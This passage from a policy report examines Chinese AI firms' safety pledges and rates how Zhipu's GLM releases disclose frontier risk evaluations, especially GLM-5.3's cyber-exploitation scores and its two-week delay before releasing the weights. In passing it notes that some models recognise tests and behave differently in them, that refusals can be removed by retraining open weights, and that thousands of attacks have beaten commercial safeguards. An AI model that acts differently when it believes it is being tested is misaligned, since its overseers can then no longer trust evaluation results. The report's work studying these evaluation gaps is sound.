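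The dates also suggest that the five additional companies joined the December 2024 pledge. The law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT* (2025) gives the total of 22 in an item dated 18 July, eight days before the revision came out. DeepSeek was one of the original seventeen, so it did not need to join again.

CAICT's plan for the revised text, however, refers to "signatory companies", so its staff must have believed that some companies were bound by it or soon would be. They may have assumed that the existing signatures carried over. Unless DeepSeek agreed to that, it is safest to hold the company to the 2024 wording, including the older Commitment VI. There may never have been a list of signatories to the revised text, so DeepSeek's absence from one is poor evidence that the company had lost interest in safety.

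### What signatories disclosed

The AIIA published the results of its reporting exercise on 18 July 2025. Eighteen of the 22 signatories supplied information, and the organisers compiled 43 practices from it under 20 labels. According to Bird & Bird, the labels included safety organisation, baselines and assessments, red-team testing, emergency response and external disclosure. The results covered all six original commitments. Because the exercise preceded the revision, it does not show how signatories carried out the new promise on misuse.

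Concordia AI found that the website's summaries were brief and "relatively generic" and gave little detailed insight into individual companies. This is plausible, because if each practice came from a single company, the average would be fewer than three per company, and the pledge has six commitments. The website may still help a small firm learn how others organise a safety team, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a particular model is dangerous.

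Bird & Bird names only Alibaba and Baidu among the eighteen companies that took part. Only five companies joined later, so at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories must have taken part, probably including Zhipu and DeepSeek. Bird & Bird, Concordia AI and CAICT do not describe an entry from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and they do not mention a frontier risk result from any company.

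The format may explain part of this. The disclosures CAICT lists include team structures, risk management plans, baselines, red-team methods and emergency procedures, all of which concern how a company works. A description of red-team methods could be informative, especially if it showed that the company tested for help with biological weapons, but it would not show how any particular model performed. Readers have to look for that in the documents released with each model.

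Other examples in CAICT's report suggest what signatories consider safety work. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into the platform. Tencent built a scanner that checks 30 types of AI component for weaknesses. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on risks in infrastructure and services, and Ant Group added filters to a financial assistant. These measures are worthwhile and match Commitments I to IV well, but a company could take all of them without learning whether its model makes it easier to cause a catastrophe.

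The July 2025 exercise partly fulfils Commitment V, because the participating companies disclosed some of their governance measures. It does not fulfil the other duties in that clause, which concern a model's capabilities and risks. The four signatories that supplied nothing did not necessarily break the pledge, since they could have published the same information elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have checked whether the disclosures were true. CAICT's 2026 report describes verification as a future task and suggests that controlled test environments and work with third parties could help ensure that companies' statements are accurate. In November 2025, CAICT published its own tests of fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which included attempts to generate malware. The results give the public some information about cyber risk, but they do not show what the three developers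 had tested or disclosed.

### After the first disclosures

Neither CAICT's January 2026 report nor the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October 2026 mention a second round of company disclosures, though a small website update could easily go without a headline. The headlines instead cover a new version of an official AI safety framework, a regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks, and talks between China and the United States. Interest may have shifted from the voluntary pledge to what the state would require.

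The pledge still has some international recognition. China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited it as a set of voluntary commitments by 17 companies, the number that originally signed.

The Chair's Statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) was issued in July 2026, a year after CAICT and its partners presented the revision at the same conference. It warns of threats from the most advanced AI to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and calls on the world's leading AI companies to develop AI prudently and "ensure the safe deployment of frontier models". This is closer to the language of frontier risk than anything in the AIIA pledge, but it is the chair's statement and does not add to what Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek promised in December 2024.

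## What counts as disclosing a frontier risk evaluation

Neither pledge defines a risk evaluation, so a fair comparison of GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek releases needs a definition first.

A frontier risk evaluation is a test of whether a model can or would contribute to a frontier risk. A test of whether the model's answers are acceptable does not qualify. A developer discloses a frontier risk evaluation if it publishes a result for the model it is releasing. Mentioning a test without giving its result does not count as disclosure.

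The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction in its index, where it grades tests for dangerous capabilities under "risk assessment" and scores on general safety benchmarks under "current harms."

### Capability, propensity and refusal

A capability is something a model can do when a user tries hard to make it, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that can break into a well-defended network has a dangerous capability. If it does so during an ordinary task, without anyone asking, it also has a dangerous propensity. A refusal is a model declining a request, and a model that refuses often may still be highly capable.

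A model's capability to cause harm matters most for misuse, because the attacker supplies the intent, while its propensity to cause harm matters more for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, CAICT, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends assessing both.

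Refusals make a model's capabilities harder to measure. If a model declines to help with a virus, the tester may not learn whether it could have helped. Some testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that cause refusals, or give the model extra tools. This is also a more realistic test for an open-weight model.

No evaluation proves that a model is safe. The model might behave worse than anything testers find, and the Singapore document concludes that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that its own evaluations of Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. Disclosed evaluations therefore vary in quality as evidence, but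 they do at least address frontier risk.

### Content security tests and the national standard

A content security test measures how often a model's output breaks legal or political limits. The main Chinese example is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute calls it a de facto compliance benchmark, because regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has met the binding rules. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but not Zhipu.

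An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Trade secrets, intellectual property | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
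| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical or financial answers | 20 |

A company should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870 or more. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the model's answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 to check by keywords or software. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

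Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, and testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second, which includes harmless questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

The 90% minimum is in the main text, while the sizes of the banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the same figures. According to its introduction, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

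The list of 31 risks does not explicitly mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Testers could ask how to make a nerve agent under the entries on terrorism or content that other laws prohibit, but a model would pass by refusing, so they would not learn whether it could have answered. The pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are insulting but not if one of them is a workable plan for starting an epidemic.

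Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argues that this kind of testing prioritizes the state's political security. He describes sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, that test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Because ten of the seventeen original AIIA signatories had input into the standard, he infers that it is probably a fair guide to what "safety" means in the pledge. This inference is plausible for the pledge's clause on red-teaming, but less so for its promises on data protection and emergency plans.

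In its 2026 report, CAICT describes the AIIA's safety benchmark as a test of content security and treats evaluating capability thresholds as a separate activity that reduces frontier risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, a draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its detailed testing requirement covers only cyber risks. The institute found no national standard in force that explicitly addresses frontier risk.

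A company may also pass the national test without any public evidence of the result. The standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, but not to publish their scores.

### Refusal rates, benchmark scores and safety training

A refusal-rate benchmark measures the share of a set of harmful requests that a model declines. Suppose two models each refuse 98% of questions about making dangerous viruses. One can provide little more than the information in a school textbook, while the other could correct an experienced virologist's mistakes. They get the same score, but anyone who gets past the second model's refusals has a far more dangerous assistant. People can often get past refusals. The Singapore document cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

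A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because its answers may be wrong. Red-teaming counts as a frontier risk evaluation if experts grade how much the answers would help an attacker, but not if they record only whether the model refused.

Capability benchmarks measure skill at fixed tasks, such as programming or graduate-level science. A high score in biology suggests that a model knows things an attacker could use, but it is weak evidence that the model could guide a beginner through months of failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that benchmarks vary greatly in quality and stop distinguishing between models once many score near the top. Some benchmarks measure dangerous skills directly, such as one from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on solving practical problems in virology. A developer that reports such a score as evidence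 about weapons risk has disclosed a frontier risk result.

A description of safety training does not disclose a risk evaluation, because it contains no measurements. A developer might say that it rewarded the model for declining harmful requests, or that it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. Filtering the data is more relevant to open-weight models, since it is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to undo, but readers would still need test results to know whether it had worked.

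### Five levels of disclosure

The following scale is this reference's own. No regulator or standards body uses it, and someone else could reasonably draw the lines differently.

| Level | Name | Evidence needed in the developer's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on safety | Only performance, design and instructions for use |
| 1 | Safety work mentioned | A description of safety training, a general warning, or a statement that tests took place, with no outcome |
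| 2 | Content or refusal results | An outcome showing how acceptable the model's answers are or how often it refuses |
| 3 | Frontier risk results | An outcome from a test of a dangerous capability or propensity, with some explanation of the risk it bears on |
| 4 | Results tied to a decision | Frontier risk results, a stated threshold, whether the model reached it, and how this affected the release |

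A release gets the highest level that any of its documents supports. It can reach level 3 even if the developer publishes no refusal rates. Levels 3 and 4 apply only to the risks the developer tested, because a test of cyber risk doesn't measure biological risk. Results for an earlier version don't count unless the developer explains why they still apply.

The line between levels 3 and 4 draws on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed after consulting 23 experts. The standard is meant to show the public what developers test, how they test it and how the results inform decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared three leading developers' reports with STREAM, partly to find where the developers could explain their results better. Level 3 is much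 less demanding than STREAM, because a developer can reach it by reporting a result too briefly for outsiders to judge the quality of the test.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is an example of level 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts examined how much the model could help with known weapons. Other tests covered virology, the design of biological sequences, and ways to evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic also tested helpful-only versions of the model.

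Anthropic had one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. It was not confident whether the model had crossed the first, and concluded that the model needed protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter measures against misuse. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, partly because the experts found it weak at work that required new approaches. Readers can see the tests, the thresholds, the remaining doubt and how the findings affected the release. They still have to trust Anthropic's account because, as one of the institute's reviewers noted, the company has no independent audit.

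The scale measures how much a developer discloses, not how safe its model is or whether the developer has kept its commitments. For example, an AIIA signatory at level 1 might still satisfy the literal wording of Commitment V.

### Hard cases

If a developer reports a 99% refusal rate for questions about biological weapons but no test of what the model knows, the release is at level 2. The subject is a frontier risk, but the measurement is still a refusal rate. Near-total refusal is reasonable evidence that a model running only on the developer's servers would contribute little to an attack, but it is weak evidence for an open-weight model.

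A company that says it tested for biological risks but withholds the results reaches level 1. If it adds that the model stayed below its threshold, it reaches level 3 because it has reported an outcome, though with little detail. It would need to publish the threshold and more of the evidence to reach level 4. The company may have good security reasons for keeping the details private, but the level depends only on what the public can learn.

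Some developers release a separate filter model that screens users' inputs and the main model's answers. Its accuracy score describes only the filter, and people who download the main model can leave the filter out. Mentioning the filter in the main model's documentation therefore supports level 1. If the developer also reports how often unacceptable answers get through when the two models run together, that is a level 2 result for the combined system.

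Tests by outsiders, such as CAICT's tests of coding models, don't raise a developer's level unless the developer commissioned them or includes the results in its own documentation.

It is harder to decide whether a cyber benchmark counts as disclosure when the company advertises the result as a strength. For example, an open-weight model's technical report might list a score of 70% on tasks that involve breaking into vulnerable software in a table of coding results. The only discussion of safety in the model's documentation might be a paragraph explaining that the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

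The paragraph on training puts the release at level 1, and without a content or refusal result it does not reach level 2. The benchmark score does not change this. There is an argument for level 3, because the benchmark measures a skill that an attacker needs, but the developer does not explain how the score relates to risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports include the assumptions that connect a model's behaviour in a test to a risk. Without them, readers can't tell whether 70% means that a beginner could now attack a hospital or that the model can repeat exercises from a security course. The score is still useful evidence about the model, and in one respect it is more trustworthy than a safety result, since a company has no motive to understate a selling point. Even a short explanation of what the score meant for misuse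 would have been enough for level 3 on cyber risk. For level 4, the developer would also have had to state a threshold and explain how the result affected its decision to publish the weights.

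## What Zhipu published: the safety framework and the GLM releases

Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but by its own account it still had not done so in spring 2026. Its most informative disclosure about a frontier risk came in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. The model card gives GLM-5.3's scores on three tests of cyber skill but no threshold, so readers can't tell what result would have led Zhipu not to release the weights at all.

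### Whether the promised framework exists

Records conflict on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. In March 2025 METR named Zhipu among the signatories that had not published one, and Zhipu was still in that group in December. In November 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute recorded on an indicator sheet that Zhipu had published its framework and was still implementing it, without naming the document. The institute's July 2026 index listed Zhipu as having no public framework.

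The November entry probably came from a form that Zhipu filled in. The institute surveys companies for each edition of its index and asks largely the same questions each time. One of the permitted answers about safety frameworks is "Published & Implementation in progress", and Zhipu's entry on the sheet uses almost the same words, including the capital letter in the middle. Zhipu apparently took part in the earlier survey, since in 2026 it answered a question about whistleblowing by reporting no changes since the previous year.

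It is less clear why Zhipu would have ticked that answer. An employee may have thought the question was about the revised AIIA pledge, which came out in July 2025 with the word "Framework" in its English title. Or the company may have had an internal document that it considered sufficient. Both explanations are guesses, but either is more likely than Zhipu having published a framework that METR missed and that Zhipu later denied having.

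In the 2026 survey, the institute asked Seoul signatories to pick the highest option that described the state of their framework. Zhipu picked "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". This is the best evidence on whether Zhipu had published a framework, because the company had an interest in claiming one if it existed. The word "yet" is part of the survey's wording, so it isn't a promise from Zhipu to publish one.

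The institute sent out the survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Zhipu was at least fourteen months late when it answered. It may have published a framework since, but the GLM-5.3 model card from August, a natural place to mention one, does not refer to any.

The institute is a little lenient towards Zhipu in its evidence sheet on frameworks. It lists the Chinese pledge for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Seoul commitments only for Mistral. It marks the question of how a company turns its risk tolerance into measurable limits as "Not Applicable" to all three Chinese developers. That is reasonable for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Zhipu accepted paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, which requires thresholds that someone could check.

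Zhipu also said in the survey that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas the other four companies that answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) all had. Forgoing such tests does not break the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to involve no outsiders if it discloses this. Zhipu also said that the released version of its flagship was the one that went through the final round of safety evaluations. By its own account, then, it runs such evaluations and has results it could report.

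The institute also considers Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". However, Zhipu publishes the weights of most of its flagship models, and that infrastructure can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### The releases before GLM-5.3

Zhipu published its report on GLM-4 in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit and before the framework was due. GLM-4.5 followed in 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 came out after the deadline and before Zhipu told the institute that it had no framework, so the public had no statement of which severe risks the company tested them for or what would have stopped their release.

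The GLM-5.3 model card cites *GLM-5* (2026) as that model's technical report. The report's abstract describes a way to handle long inputs with less computation, a faster system for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and better results on long software projects. The abstract is weak evidence of what the rest of the report covers, since developers that run safety tests often don't mention them in the abstract. But the report appeared six months before GLM-5.3, so it can't include safety results for that model.

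Public scores on CyberGym, a University of California, Berkeley benchmark that tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software, show how quickly a dangerous skill was growing. The Italian consultancy noze, in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), found three of Zhipu's own entries on the public leaderboard: GLM-4.7 at 23.5%, GLM-5 at 43.2% and GLM-5.1 at 68.7%. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 lists GLM-5.2 at 77.2%. The GLM-5.2 score may come from slightly different settings, but the overall rise is too large for that to explain it.

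Zhipu submitted these scores to a ranking, where higher is better. A company with a safety framework would also have had to use them to judge how close the model was to a risk threshold, as Paragraph II of the Seoul text calls for. Such a company would want to know early about a score that more than doubles within two or three versions.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis. The licence allows almost any use, including commercial use and modification. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though behind the leading American models.

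### What the GLM-5.3 scores measure

The GLM-5.3 model card has a short passage headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", which says the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected". It gives results on three cyber benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Highest score of an American model on Zhipu's card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
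| ExploitBench | Turn 41 flaws in a browser component into attacks, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Complete exploitation tasks (869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved | 216 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | The same tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |

GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym, but this is the least worrying of the three. The tasks come from flaws that OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-hunting programme, had already found in 188 software projects. The model has to write an input that makes the software fail in a way that a checking tool can detect. Attackers need this skill, but most attacks require further steps after the crash.

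CyberGym scores also depend heavily on how much information the model is given about the flaw. noze cites the benchmark's own paper, in which one older model succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Zhipu reports the number of tasks, the time allowed and the steps taken to prevent cheating in its model card, but not which level of information the model received, so comparisons with the public leaderboard or another company's figure are uncertain.

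ExploitBench is closer to what an attacker does. It uses flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and ranks the steps of an attack as sixteen achievements in five tiers. The lowest involve crashing the program, and the higher ones involve reading and writing memory that should be inaccessible. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench, and it solved more than three times as many tasks on ExploitGym with the two-hour limit.

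An average of 54.4% could mean that GLM-5.3 got halfway to a complete attack on most flaws, or that it completed the attack on some and failed on the rest. The difference matters a great deal for risk. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, on 41 tasks. It didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of them, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. Yet Kimi K3 has an ExploitBench score of 32.2% on Zhipu's card. The card doesn't include the number of attacks GLM-5.3 completed, which would therefore be the most useful figure.

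noze points out another weakness of the benchmark. A model sometimes earns an achievement by exploiting a different flaw from the one in the task, and for one model this happened in nearly two out of three cases. That makes the score a poor measure of whether the model understood a particular flaw. It is less reassuring about risk, since an attacker who gets into a system doesn't much care which flaw let him in.

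Comparisons on ExploitGym also need care. A second noze article, *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), explains that Zhipu adjusted the "two hours" to each model's speed instead of using clock time, which gives slower models a fairer chance. Zhipu tested only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max this way, so the figures for American models come from elsewhere.

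The word "emergent" on the card suggests a surprise, but the result was only partly unexpected. Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company seems not to have planned how much better the model would also become at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found. This is a strong argument for thresholds with regular testing during training, so that a company can learn that a skill is exceeding its plans before the model is finished.

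### The two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. This is the only GLM release described here whose weights Zhipu publicly delayed because of cyber risk.

The delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model in the meantime, and the API opened to outside programmers on 19 August, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. Treating hosted access differently is sensible because Zhipu keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers, but customers were already using the model during the extra evaluation.

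Axios also describes a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Paying customers had the model too, so the partners presumably received something more, such as a version with fewer refusals.

#### What the partners tested

Yicai reports that more than ten groups had worked with Zhipu since GLM-5.2, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An-Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu security team. They used Zhipu's models to search real software for vulnerabilities and found 2,436 in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and internet protocols. Yicai calls this red-teaming, but the groups were testing other people's software, not whether the models would help a criminal.

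The findings are still some evidence of capability, because they show that experts with these models can find many serious flaws. They don't show how much of the work the models did. When noze checked Zhipu's public register on 18 August, one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of the findings. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security company NSFOCUS had submitted several hundred more. noze concluded that these were the results of a disclosure programme rather than of a model. The count also began with GLM-5.2, so it doesn't isolate what GLM-5.3 added.

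*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the two weeks as "safety evaluation with vetted security partners", which suggests that some partners examined the model itself. Neither that article nor the model card describes such a test. A useful test would have been to retrain the model to remove its refusals, as anyone could do after the release, and then see how far a person with modest skills could get with an attack. Zhipu may have done this, and if so, publishing the result would have informed the public far more than another benchmark score.

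The partners were not all independent of Zhipu either, since Tencent is one of its investors. That did not necessarily affect the work of Tencent's security team, but a framework would normally describe how the company handles such ties.

#### What came out with the weights

Sources differ on when the delay ended. noze gives 25 August, three days before the company's deadline. The technology news site IT之家 (IT Home) reported on 29 August, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), that Zhipu had announced the release the previous evening. 28 August is more convincing, because the report was written the next day and the date matches the promised two weeks. The dates may differ because Zhipu created the download page on the 25th and opened it to the public on the 28th.

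In the statement quoted by IT之家, Zhipu said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The word "added" (追加) implies that Zhipu had already done an ordinary evaluation. The model card published with the weights does not report the results of either evaluation and has no section on safety. It does have fifteen notes on how Zhipu ran its benchmarks, including details such as sampling settings and time limits.

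The card also gives the same cyber scores that Zhipu announced on 14 August. If the company strengthened the model's safeguards during the delay, as it had said it would, the card doesn't show what changed or how well the new safeguards work.

The licence has one safety provision. A company must pass a security review by Zhipu before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than 10 billion dollars over twelve months. noze notes that Zhipu alone decides what the review covers. The rest of the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word.

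This clause seems unlikely to do much about misuse. The companies it covers are among the largest in the world and mostly have their own security departments, while a criminal who downloads the weights is unlikely to follow the licence. The clause could still help because large hosts serve many people, and a review could require them to filter dangerous requests. It also gives Zhipu some say over its biggest commercial rivals, which may be part of why Zhipu included it.

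Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the plain MIT licence, so even the largest hosts need no review. Flash seems to have come out before the delay on the larger model's weights ended, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported its release while those weights were still due. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to noze. The larger model's scores can't replace a test of Flash, which has less than half as many parameters and may be much weaker at cyberattacks.

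#### Whether two weeks was long enough

Delaying a model's release can protect people in two ways. The developer may learn something that changes its decision, or defenders can repair their software before attackers get the model. The repairs would have needed a longer delay. On 18 August, 2,383 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities in Zhipu's register were still under embargo, meaning their details weren't yet public, usually because maintainers were still working on a repair. Zhipu released the weights about ten days later, and someone with the model could then have used it to look for the same flaws.

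Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing model, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work. This requirement is permanent, whereas Zhipu's restriction was temporary.

The best argument for Zhipu's choice is that defenders benefit from open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help. A registration scheme could in principle have served Hugging Face too, but perhaps not as quickly. Early tests of Kimi K3 also suggest that an open model can have a respectable exploitation score and still fail to complete a serious attack. But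 GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3, so those tests provide only limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

### Whether the delay meets the Seoul commitments

GLM-5.3 beat every other model in Zhipu's own table on CyberGym. On a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 60 points, one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These results make it hard for Zhipu to argue that the model was behind the frontier and therefore not covered by the Seoul commitments.

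The delay best fits paragraph I, which covers assessing risks before deployment. Zhipu recognised that publishing the weights would create a greater risk than selling access, so it evaluated the model again, which is good practice. But it deployed GLM-5.3 to customers before finishing the extra evaluation. Whether it fully met paragraph I depends on how thorough the earlier evaluation was, and the model card does not describe that evaluation.

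The release falls short on Paragraph II, which covers thresholds. Zhipu evidently had some idea of a level that called for caution, because it treated GLM-5.3 differently from GLM-5.2. But outsiders can infer that level only from the company's actions, so they can't check whether a model has crossed it or predict how Zhipu will treat the next one. Even if GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench justified a two-week delay, nobody outside the company can say what 70% would justify.

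Other signatories have shown that a cyber threshold is possible. Under Meta's framework, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute, a model that scores below a set level on a group of simple cyber challenges counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and a model that scores above it goes on to harder tests. Outsiders can therefore dispute Meta's choice of challenges or level, which they can't do for Zhipu because it published no cyber threshold.

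The commitments also require a company to withhold a model if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. Zhipu gave the release date for the weights along with the announcement, which noze quotes: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". The company could still have withheld the weights if the evaluation had gone badly, but an evaluation with a fixed end date and no stated condition for passing looks more like a waiting period than a test. The public cannot tell whether the model could have failed.

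The exception in paragraph VII could well cover the prompts that got past the model's refusals, or details of unrepaired flaws. Zhipu might argue that publishing a threshold or the evaluation's results would also help attackers. That is a poor reason to omit the threshold, particularly because the company has already published exact scores on two exploitation benchmarks, which attackers can use to choose a model to download.

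The release does better on transparency. Zhipu told the public that it saw a risk, explained why it was delaying the weights, and said it would lose control of the model after publishing them. Some of its security partners are known by name, which partly addresses paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders. The delay carries out part of what a safety framework would require, in one case and for one risk. It can't replace a framework, because Zhipu has made no public commitment to do the same again.

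The AIIA pledge is less demanding, and GLM-5.3 meets more of it. The delay and the review clause are safety measures for an open release, and the announcement included a warning about a risk. The remaining doubt is about red-teaming, because the accounts of the evaluation don't show what testers did before paying customers first got the model.

### GLM-5.4

Zhipu kept only part of the August procedure for its next flagship, GLM-5.4. 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reported that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service and users of several coding platforms, including Trae and Qoder, got the model on 23 November. Zhipu held back API access pending a safety evaluation.

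This order is slightly stricter than the one for GLM-5.3, whose API opened while the extra evaluation was still under way. But the first users again had access before the evaluation was complete. Anyone can pay for the coding service, so it is hardly a closed trial, and a coding model is likely to interest people who want to attack software. Opening a model to all subscribers would count as deployment on any ordinary reading of the Seoul text.

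The API opened on 2 December, nine days after the launch, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Since Zhipu had made the API conditional on the safety evaluation, the opening implies that the company completed it and was satisfied with the result. This is weaker evidence than a published finding, and it doesn't show which risks the evaluation covered. In China, "safety evaluation" (安全评估) could just as well refer to content security.

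According to 罗's report, the only problem Zhipu mentioned at the launch was the model's tendency to slip into very long periods of reasoning. The company presented this mostly as an advantage, because the model kept correcting itself and its results kept improving. It is a limitation for customers who pay for computing time, and disclosing it fits the part of both pledges about capabilities and limitations, but it has little to do with frontier risk.

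吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December 2026 with about three trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the current base model. Zhipu achieved all of GLM-5.3's gains without changing the base model, so applying the same training to a new base of that size could bring another large increase in cyber skill. GLM-5.5 would be a good occasion for Zhipu to state a threshold before the scores are known.

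### Disclosure levels of the GLM releases

On the scale from 0 to 4, GLM-5.3 reaches level 3, and only for cyber risk.

| Release | Date | What the documentation shows about safety | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 | June 2024 to June 2026 | No settled finding | Not rated |
| GLM-5.3, model card alone | August 2026 | Cyber scores presented as performance; no safety section | 0 |
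| GLM-5.3, announcement and model card together | August 2026 | Cyber scores, a warning about the risk and a delay of the weights; no threshold | 3, for cyber risk only |
| GLM-5.4, launch announcement | November 2026 | A safety evaluation before the API opened; no outcome in the announcement | 1 |

The first four releases have no rating because a level depends on the full text of a release's documents. An abstract, a leaderboard entry or a licence isn't enough to determine it, and "not rated" doesn't mean zero.

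GLM-5.3 is a close case. The card alone would stay at level 0, because it lists the cyber scores among other achievements without explaining what they mean for misuse. In the announcement, however, Zhipu connected the model's ability to find and exploit flaws with a danger in releasing the weights. This is enough for level 3, which requires a result and some account of the risk it bears on. The warning counts even though Zhipu also used the scores to advertise the model in the same announcement, though a stricter reader could disagree.

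The two-week evaluation does not raise GLM-5.3's level. Zhipu stated that it took place but gave no outcome in the card, which would earn level 1 if there were no benchmark scores. GLM-5.3 falls short of level 4 mainly because the threshold is missing. Zhipu had already announced a reason for the delay, so a few more sentences might have been enough to reach level 4.

The rating doesn't extend to other dangers. The GLM-5.3 card has no results on biological or chemical weapons, or on whether the model might act against its users' wishes or escape their control. Its one general knowledge test with a bearing on science, Humanity's Last Exam, covers many subjects and is very weak evidence of whether the model could help someone grow a virus. The card lacks these results even though the model is now on a great many computers that Zhipu doesn't control.

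## What Alibaba published with its Qwen releases

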